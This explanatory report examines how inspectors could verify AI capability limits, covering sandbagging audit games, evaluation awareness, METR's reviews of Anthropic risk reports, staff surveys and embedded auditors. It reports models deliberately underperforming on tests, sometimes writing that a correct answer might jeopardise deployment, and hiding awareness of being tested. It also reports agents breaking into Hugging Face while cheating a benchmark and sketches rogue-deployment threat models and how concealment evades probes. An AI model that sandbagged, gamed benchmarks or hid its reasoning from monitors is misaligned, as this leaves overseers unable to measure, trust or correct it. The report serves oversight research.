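*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of several methods by researchers from AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two hid an ability that a password could release, and three were honest. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were hiding an ability. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer, so that odd behaviour alone would not show that a model was hiding an ability.

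The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activations. It then had another 80 in which it could also train the models. It gave these probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
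| Baobab | Honest, with odd writing habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right about one of the five models. It accused all three honest models of sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After the second phase it was right about two, fewer than coin tosses would get on average, and it still accused two of the honest models. The rules may have made the team sound surer than it was, because to win it had to give a sandbagging model at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging.

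These results can't provide a general error rate. Three false accusations out of three are statistically consistent with a true rate as low as 29 per cent. The blue team made no false accusations in an easier practice round, where the honest models had no quirks. The comparison suggests that the rate depends heavily on how unusual honest models look, which inspectors would find hard to know in advance.

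Each method failed differently. Testers who read transcripts became somewhat suspicious of Oak but found nothing wrong with Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. They also found plenty of apparent evidence against honest models. One of these, Yew, was a copy of the small model that the blue team was using as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The testers expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. If a treaty presumed large models to be dangerous until shown otherwise, as the START I rule might suggest, inspectors could make the same error.

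Prompting was no more reliable. Oak gained 8 percentage points with one prompt, but some honest models gained as much or more, even from prompts unrelated to the task. The prompts tested included Bible verses. The testers never found a principled way to tell which gains were signs of hidden ability.

Asking a model directly needs even fewer resources, but it can produce false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models, including ordinary ones that had not been trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three questions, Llama-3.1-8B on six, and three other ordinary models on none.

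The best evidence in the first phase came from probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate whether it is being deceptive. Probes gave a clear signal for Cedar across many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on it. They failed on Oak, and Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives triggered them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), reviewing later work, reports that probes still vary from model to model and generalise poorly to new kinds of deception.

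After the contest, Taylor and colleagues also tried adding noise to the models. On tasks where the models were sandbagging, the best noisy version beat the original by 9 per cent on average, compared with 4 per cent on tasks where they performed well. The gap had been much wider for models that were simply told to fail. Another tool, which breaks activations into interpretable features, found some features related to errors and hedging in the two sandbagging models. But in the unmodified model they were built from, the strongest feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, which could have looked just as suspicious.

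### Removing concealment without proving it

Training on one correct demonstration of a task was the most successful method. It restored Cedar's full performance, and analysis after the contest showed it would have worked on Oak too. The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking tasks. Training Oak on other tasks revealed nothing, because Oak hid only one ability. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't improve any model's performance.

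Some honest models also improved after seeing one demonstration. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, which helped convince the blue team, wrongly, that it was sandbagging. That error is serious if the purpose is to detect sandbagging, but it matters much less for verifying a limit on ability, because evaluators should compare the higher score with the limit, whatever kept the earlier score down.

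The higher score after training can still mislead. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking tasks after training but only 13 when given its password, so the training did far more than unlock hidden ability. Nearly every model also learned to play perfect noughts and crosses from one game, because the opponent always made the same moves and the model could copy the winning sequence. Inspectors therefore need to score the trained model on tasks it can't solve by memorising an answer.

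An agreement could treat exceeding the limit separately from cheating. The model's score after training would determine whether it exceeds the limit, while an accusation of cheating would need further evidence, such as instructions or training records that show intent. This would also cover developers who hide an ability by mistake, which Taylor and colleagues note can happen when training meant to remove a dangerous ability only suppresses it.

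Inspectors would need permission to train the model, and a good demonstration of each ability the agreement limits. They could get a demonstration of a well-defined hacking task, but there may be no correct example to train on for open-ended research or anything beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning can replace demonstrations only if graders can judge the results and the model sometimes succeeds. A more calculating model might also perform well whenever it recognised that it was being trained, and continue to hold back elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

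### What a planted secret can prove

When testers miss an ability that researchers deliberately hid in a model, the result shows that the testing method can fail. It can't be used to estimate how often real models hide abilities, because the researchers created the concealment themselves.

The planted versions may also be easier or harder to expose than natural ones. They may be easier because a lock added late in training may be easier to remove. In a small-scale experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. They may be harder because the contest's red team trained its models to underperform without reasoning about it. A real model might first have to work out that it was being tested and decide what to do, and a monitor could catch that reasoning if the model wrote it down. Taylor and colleagues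 think that without specific training, today's models probably couldn't sandbag in a way that reliably escapes detection, though they can't make strong assurances.

For an agreement between rivals, the red team is a better stand-in for a dishonest developer than for a deceptive model. It knew roughly what the testers would try and trained its models accordingly. The rules barred it from training them against the probes, but a real developer would face no such restriction. Research on detection may also help people hide ability. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that an auditor could use its analysis to expose hidden ability and a bad actor could use it to make concealment harder to overcome.

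### How well ordinary models recognise tests

A model that underperforms in tests without being made to, but not in normal use, must be able to tell the two apart. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they can study it in models that nobody has trained to hide anything. Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure it systematically. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real-use transcript. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents using tools.

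*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in September with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. Models also recognised many standard benchmarks as tests, including ones that measure ability.

These scores depend on how researchers test the models. The same model could score up to 0.08 lower when the questions had been chosen to suit a different model, which is more than the gap between some successive releases. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for another 11 per cent of the variation in judgements of those transcripts. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects, but they still had to assume that the models answered honestly, and a model that hid its abilities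 might also hide its ability to recognise a test.

Even a model that can recognise a test when asked may never otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Researchers look for spontaneous awareness in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that written awareness rose from 2 per cent in an early checkpoint of an experimental OpenAI training run to 20.6 per cent in a late one. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during training. The tests differed, so the figures aren't comparable, but both rises show that awareness can grow a lot within a single training run.

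The true rates may be higher. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls written awareness a lower bound, because models are probably sometimes aware without writing it down and outside researchers often see only part of the reasoning. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Li and colleagues cite, Anthropic also recognises that a model may identify a test silently. OpenAI has warned that reasoning about oversight may not stay readable as training continues. If written awareness falls, the model could therefore have stopped noticing tests or just stopped mentioning them.

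Researchers have begun to build models for studying silent awareness of tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) describes a model trained to leave a marker whenever it recognises a test, while seldom saying so in its reasoning. Other researchers can check whether their methods detect this awareness. Like the password-locked models, this one can show which methods work but not how common silent awareness is.

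### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Evaluation awareness has already weakened a developer's case for one of its models. In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which examines whether the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic based its argument partly on an alignment assessment, a set of tests of whether the model had harmful goals of its own, which found no evidence of dangerous, consistent goals. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.

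METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about the claim that the model couldn't hide its goals. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios, including traps that would tempt a misaligned model to misbehave. METR expected models to recognise these scenarios as artificial, so good behaviour in them was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, unless Anthropic also measured how often the model noticed and how this affected its behaviour. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

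METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's chief evidence that the model could not do a junior researcher's job. This was a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could do the job within three months, even with better tools. Three had originally called this likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their minds when Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. It also wanted stronger elicitation, including further training, in tests of whether the model could conceal its reasoning.

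METR reviewed two versions of the report. Anthropic revised the first version after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR dropped eight of its objections in the second review. METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the original version. METR would have been less confident in its verdict if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence would not be available under an agreement that required approval before release.

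*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that another outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results could not be relied on.

### From recognising a test to failing it

Evaluation awareness matters more for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A behavioural test is supposed to show what a model would do when it thinks the situation is real, so recognising the test can undermine the whole result. But a model that recognises a test of ability can still show its ability, as a student can in an exam. It might even score higher if it uses that recognition to cheat.

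The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is mixed. Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour went up when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and went down when they added awareness. Anthropic found that interfering with activations linked to this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes led to more misaligned actions, and its 2026 system card for Opus 4.7 reports similar effects. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) concludes that awareness has already influenced the results of such tests.

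Other researchers found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports two of them. In one experiment, only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they believed they were being observed. In another, models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The paper also notes that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. If that holds generally, capability tests, which matter most for verifying a capability limit, are less affected.

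Recognising an ability test lowers a model's score only if the model also has some reason to do badly and can fail convincingly. To escape notice, it must also keep this out of its written reasoning. Researchers have found evidence for each step, but mostly in separate experiments.

In the closest case, nobody had trained or told the models to fail. In an experiment by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, models looking through files found a note saying that they would not be deployed if they scored too well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 then underperformed. Tice and colleagues adapted this set-up and found that Mistral Large, though told to do its best, solved only two-thirds of 30 school mathematics problems. When they added the right noise, it solved all of them.

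This shows that an ordinary model can sandbag when it has a reason to. But the researchers supplied the reason and, in the Mistral version, made sure the model had read the note. Mistral Large also revealed that it was sandbagging, writing that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, so it would give a wrong one. None of these experiments found an ordinary model that silently hid a dangerous ability in a real evaluation. Such a model would be hard to find, though, so this is only weak evidence that there are none.

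Inspectors of a capability limit can reduce the risk that a model hides an ability, even if they don't know whether it recognises the test. They can search its reasoning for plans to fail, then train it on a correct demonstration and test it again. Behavioural tests have no equivalent remedy, because training the model to behave well would change the behaviour that inspectors want to observe. A claim that a model has a dangerous ability but wouldn't use it therefore needs evidence beyond its behaviour in tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as a reason for evaluators to have access to a model's internals.

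## Expert judgement when tests run out

Inspectors can often bring out a hidden hacking skill by training the model on a correct example, because they know what a successful attack looks like. They have no such example for automating AI research, and no quick way to score the result. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when its newest model did well on most of the company's research tests. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher.

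### Why research resists testing

A research project can last for months, but a developer wants test results within weeks. If evaluators compared a model with people on 20 three-month projects, the human side alone would take five years of researchers' time, and the developer might well replace the model before the first project ended.

The work is also open-ended. Researchers choose which question to study, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and give up on ideas that aren't working. These decisions have no answer key, so people have to judge them, and the judges may not know who was right until a later model turns out better or worse. The most realistic tasks come from a developer's unpublished projects, which it doesn't want competitors to see. A model may have read the answers to tasks from published projects during training.

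Evaluators use short tasks as a proxy for projects that take months. A model that can't do a day of a researcher's work can't do the whole job, so failure on short tasks is evidence that it can't run a months-long project. Once a model does well on the short tasks, the tests no longer show whether it could run one.

### The survey of 16 staff

The threshold Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.6 was the ability to do the whole job of a remote junior researcher at the company. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes this as a very high bar that requires reliable work over long periods.

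Most of the tests were no longer useful for establishing the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the model reached or came close to the top score on most tasks in one internal suite of research problems. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to a junior researcher if the model had scored below 0.6 on a second suite, but it scored 0.613. The suite's designer had set that threshold by judgement, so the result already depended on an expert's opinion. The model had more room to improve on one test, a set of 45 hard software problems, of which it solved about 21.

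Anthropic then asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. It deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance as well as research. Some of their experience with the model came from earlier checkpoints.

The *Risk Report* stated that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. They said it couldn't manage a week-long, loosely defined task by itself, didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities, lacked taste, and struggled to revise a plan when new information came in. The same people estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent.

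Anthropic followed up with the five respondents who had first answered something other than "unlikely". It concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

However, the system card acknowledges that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. Their opinion matters because the threshold concerns what the model can do in its best set-up. Anthropic also had evidence that the set-up affected performance. On a task of making a low-level program run faster, an experimental harness more than doubled the standard harness's result. SmarterX reports a score of 427 on this task, against a threshold of 300, which represented 40 hours of human work.

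Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on Opus 4.6 after one internal team had assessed the model and another had criticised the assessment. Staff had also used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own tests, but thought the risk was small for this model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

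### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR rated each objection by severity. A "significant" issue created real uncertainty about a claim without changing METR's view of the conclusion, while a "critical" one would have changed it.

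A significant objection concerned the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A respondent who saw a 45 per cent chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would have given the same answer as one who saw no chance. Even if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option below 1 per cent or letting people enter any percentage.

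METR also doubted that staff could estimate such probabilities well. In its own earlier trial, developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. This shows that impressions from daily work are unreliable, but not that Anthropic's staff understated what AI could do, because the developers had overstated it. METR was most sceptical when people who hadn't used a model much estimated what it might do with better elicitation, which is close to the survey question.

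The survey's wording may have biased answers downwards, although METR considered this a minor issue. The title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level that the threshold would trigger, and the first lines described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic's follow-up had a similar weakness. It contacted only the five people whose answers counted against a rule-out. Some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds on reflection, but because they weren't asked, the number of worrying answers could only fall. Anthropic could have avoided this by going back to everyone or to a random selection. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, so it rated this objection as minor too.

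The follow-up also produced an error in the published result. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered this a significant fault in the original report. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some only after a follow-up, and one didn't answer the question.

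METR called the small sample a minor issue, and it probably isn't the main problem. Five of the 16 first answers were something other than "unlikely". If those 16 people were a random sample of staff, the share of all staff who would answer that way could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 59 per cent. Surveying 500 people would narrow that range, but their opinions would be no better informed. One researcher who had built an unusually good harness might know more about the model's limits than the other 499.

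Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied with the objection that matters most for a written limit, which is that AI could speed up progress dramatically before it reached that point. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, research would not be fully automated, but it might still move far faster and bring the dangers that Anthropic wanted to prevent. An agreement that banned only full automation would permit this arrangement.

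METR also found a gap in Anthropic's use of AI research as an early indicator for all other fields. It thought this approach was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument that dangerous automation would not come first in another field, such as biology.

### The evidence that settled METR's view

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report. Anthropic's private material, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, helped somewhat, but METR still needed evidence from elsewhere. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 on software tasks and had seen early results from another benchmark, MirrorCode. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

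This last piece of evidence is fairly strong against full automation, which would be hard to miss if thousands of organisations had access to it. It is weaker against a partial speed-up inside one company, which outsiders might not notice.

METR reviewed the *Risk Report* as it stood in April and then a version with the changes it expected Anthropic to make. One change corrected the account of the missing answer. The other restored the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the tooling improvements but the report had left out. These changes made the description more accurate but added no new evidence about the model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it, and it didn't remove any passages. METR wants to limit that right to removing sensitive information in future.

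Anthropic assessed its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April under a new threshold, but its evidence changed only partly. A developer could now cross the threshold either by replacing its researchers or by doubling its rate of progress, which addressed METR's point about acceleration. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, notes published by hugobowne, the model beat the best human results on all the automated research tasks, and Anthropic surveyed 18 people, two more than before. The company again found that the model fell short of the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its system card also included examples in which the model did worse than research staff. Outsiders can examine these examples, although Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

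### A doubling caused by AI

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering February to July. By then it had a new test for the question it had put to staff in February. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes this test, CoBench, in which a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Anthropic estimated that a score of 85 per cent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8.

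Outsiders would find these figures hard to interpret. Anthropic keeps the problems private, and the 85 per cent mark is its own estimate. It had also removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers that model's score compared with the others. The test gives the model a problem that somebody has already identified, so it doesn't measure whether the model can choose a good one. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress.

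Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic would keep Model 2 for internal use, so the public evidence that reassured METR about Opus 4.6 will not exist for Model 2. If developers increasingly keep their most capable research models to themselves, outside reviewers will lose this source of evidence for the models that matter most to a limit on automated research.

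Anthropic treats the threshold's other criterion, AI doubling the company's pace of progress, as an early warning. The company is most worried about a feedback loop that would increase the effective scale of training by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

The warning may leave less time than this range suggests. In the policy's worked example, effective scale grows 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold at double the pace. Growth of 1,000-fold requires only about 3.1 times the normal pace (9^3.1 ≈ 1,000), and the top of the range requires about 10.5 times. A developer that learned only from a report six months later that it had doubled its pace might already be close to the bottom of the range.

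Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the lower confidence to the saturation of Anthropic's best tests.

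To check the claim, an outsider would have to measure the pace of progress and estimate what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Progress also depends on computing power, staff and luck, and a single strong model can put a company ahead of its trend for a few months. The Mythos models were several months ahead of the earlier trend, as thezvi notes, but Anthropic believed AI assistance had not caused the jump. If it had attributed the jump to AI, its estimate of the acceleration would have been higher.

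Staff productivity can't replace the missing figure. Anthropic estimated in April that AI had made its staff about four times as productive, but argued that this fell short of doubling progress because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. That conclusion depends on how steeply returns diminish. In a simple model, the pace of progress is proportional to uᵃ, where u is productivity and a smaller a means steeper diminishing returns. With u = 4, progress runs 1.5 times as fast if a is 0.3, twice as fast if a is 0.5 and 2.3 times as fast if a is 0.6. Two experts who assume different values of a could therefore accept the same productivity figure and disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

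Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reported that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report appeared. METR later reviewed the section on research. Even with weeks of access to the company, METR narrowed the disagreement over the threshold but could not settle it.

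### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

Models can rate far more work than people could and apply the same instructions to all of it. But a Claude model rating Claude's work might share its blind spots or give it too much credit. The February figure was low, so if the same raters and rules produced both figures, they wrongly credited Claude with less than 1 per cent of the work that month. Errors at that rate couldn't explain the rise to 26 per cent, but the error rate could have grown since, as staff delegated more and it became harder to tell who was leading.

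Outsiders could check the ratings with a modest amount of work if Anthropic let them see the records. They would need to rate roughly 300 randomly chosen pieces of work to estimate a share of about 26 per cent to within 5 percentage points. They would also have to confirm that the records were complete and agree on how to weight the pieces, because a hundred small experiments led by Claude might matter less than one senior researcher's decision about what to train next.

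Even an accurate index would not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude led took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if supervision takes time or if Claude leads experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running. An agreement meant to keep people in charge of research could directly limit the share of work that AI leads, but one meant to limit the pace of progress would need other evidence as well as the index.

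### Treating a threshold as crossed

When experts can't establish that a model falls below a threshold, a developer can treat the model as having crossed it, which is called precautionary classification. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI has done it several times.

| Model | Date | Classification | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3, for weapons risks | Uplift of 2.53 times in a planning trial, against a mark of 2.8 |
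| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, for biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, for cyber | Treated as High as a precaution |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Possibly Critical, for cyber | "Cannot rule out" on 7 August, then a firm finding on 1 September |

Anthropic had a clear reason not to rely on the threshold of 2.8 times uplift for Opus 4. Participants with the model scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, while the control group scored 25 per cent. If we treat the control score as exact, the uplift was between about 2 and 3 times, so the model could have been above or below the threshold.

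Simple decision theory can justify this kind of caution. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and H the harm from leaving them out when they were needed. Safeguards are worth applying when p is greater than C/(C + H). If H is 99 times C, they are worth applying at any probability above 1 per cent. A 50 per cent cut-off makes sense only if C and H are equal. The Opus 4.6 survey used a 50 per cent cut-off, although it concerned a catastrophic danger.

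Anthropic limited the consequences of wrongly judging Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, as it would if those models had crossed the threshold. It said it didn't want its compliance to depend on such difficult and subjective assessments. Opus 4.6 already had the security protections that the threshold would have required, so the extra caution was a relatively small burden.

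Precaution also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A developer that must apply safeguards until it can rule out a danger gains nothing from weak tests and has a reason to pay for better ones. Astra shows the advantage of acting early. OpenAI began to change its safety practices while still gathering evidence, and the evidence then confirmed its suspicion.

The drawback is that other people learn less about the model from its classification. Suppose a developer classifies 20 models as High, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reaching that level. On average only one would, and a government reading the list couldn't tell which. A developer that already treats a series of models as High may also have no further step to take when one of them does reach that level, so the public could miss the event that the threshold was supposed to signal.

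In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents, while acknowledging that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" (rud.is). The rating alone does not show whether the models had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become more cautious.

A false alarm could also do much more harm under an agreement between rivals. These companies applied safeguards under policies they had written and could revise. But if a treaty banned every model above the threshold, treating uncertain models as violations would in effect lower the limit, and a developer could lose a model that complied. Developers would then have a strong incentive to claim more confidence than their evidence supported. Even under voluntary policies, thezvi expects developers to rewrite a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and argues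 that they should honour it anyway, because developers rushing to release a model can easily rationalise crossing it.

An agreement could keep much of the benefit by separately recording the rules applied to a model and the finding about its ability. A developer would report that it was applying the rules for the Critical level, for example, and state whether tests had demonstrated the ability or only failed to rule it out. It would also estimate the probability that the model had the ability. The stricter rules could apply immediately, with a deadline for further tests so that a provisional classification didn't become permanent by default. OpenAI came close to this in its two announcements about Astra, making clear in the first that it was still uncertain and in the second that it no longer was.

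## Audits from inside the developer

OpenAI made clear in its two announcements about Astra how certain it was, but outsiders could not judge whether its evidence justified that certainty. Most evidence of this kind stays with the developer, in unreleased models, test logs, internal messages and staff memories. During 2026 several developers let outside researchers examine some of it, on terms the developers largely controlled.

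### What each kind of access can answer

Auditors can have very different kinds of access, and each kind lets them investigate a question about a model's abilities that they would struggle to settle without it.

| Access | Question about capability |
|---|---|
| Public use of the model | Can an ordinary customer already get dangerous help? |
| A version with safeguards removed | Does the model lack the ability, or does it only refuse? |
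| Visible reasoning | Did the model fail because the task was too hard, or did it write down a plan to fail? |
| Training checkpoints | When did the ability appear, and did later training remove it or only hide it? |
| Internal records | Does the developer have a stronger model or a better harness than the one it submitted? |
| Conversations with staff | What have daily users seen the model do that no test covers? |

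Testers often have the first two kinds. The last two matter most when a limit applies to a whole company, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research does. The Indian Express lists three internal models (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but not released. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models undermine that argument, and METR's estimate that progress had sped up 1.9 times depends on them.

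Records also have gaps that only staff can fill, because auditors can't ask for a document they don't know exists. So it matters a great deal who chooses the interviewees. Suppose 10 of a company's 200 researchers know that a model can do something its official tests missed. If auditors interview 20 researchers at random, they have about a two in three chance of including at least one of the 10, but the chance could be zero if the company picks the 20.

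### Four companies in one audit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws on access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning. Each company also supplied private information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which private facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

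METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, which is largely a question of capability, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, as well as eight open-ended challenges and what the companies said about their use of agents. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

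METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. The second finding rules out a capability, and METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It expected the finding to go out of date within months.

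Some of the evidence could not have come from any outside test. METR used information about the models' design to establish that none of the four companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. This strengthens the case for searching a model's written reasoning for plans to fail, at least complicated ones.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits and additions in response. But any company could have left the exercise, without public notice, at any time before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly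 defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says it made several of these choices because it needed good working relationships with the companies.

Letting companies withdraw without disclosure would be a serious flaw in a report meant to verify compliance. If two more companies had joined METR's pilot and then withdrawn after seeing bad private findings, readers would have the same report on four companies and wouldn't know about the other two. METR was open about this and did not design the pilot for robust accountability. Under an agreement, the auditor would have to list as unverified any company that withdrew. It would also have to report on each company by name, because readers can't tell from a statement about agents across the industry which developer has exceeded a limit.

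### The agreements of autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access".

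Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

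OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed, and they differ from METR's at Anthropic on almost every point that affects an auditor's independence.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Subject** | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
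| **Staff** | May share information as they would with a colleague, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
| **Use of conversations** | No special restriction announced | Apollo can publish what staff said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
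| **Redaction** | Only in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
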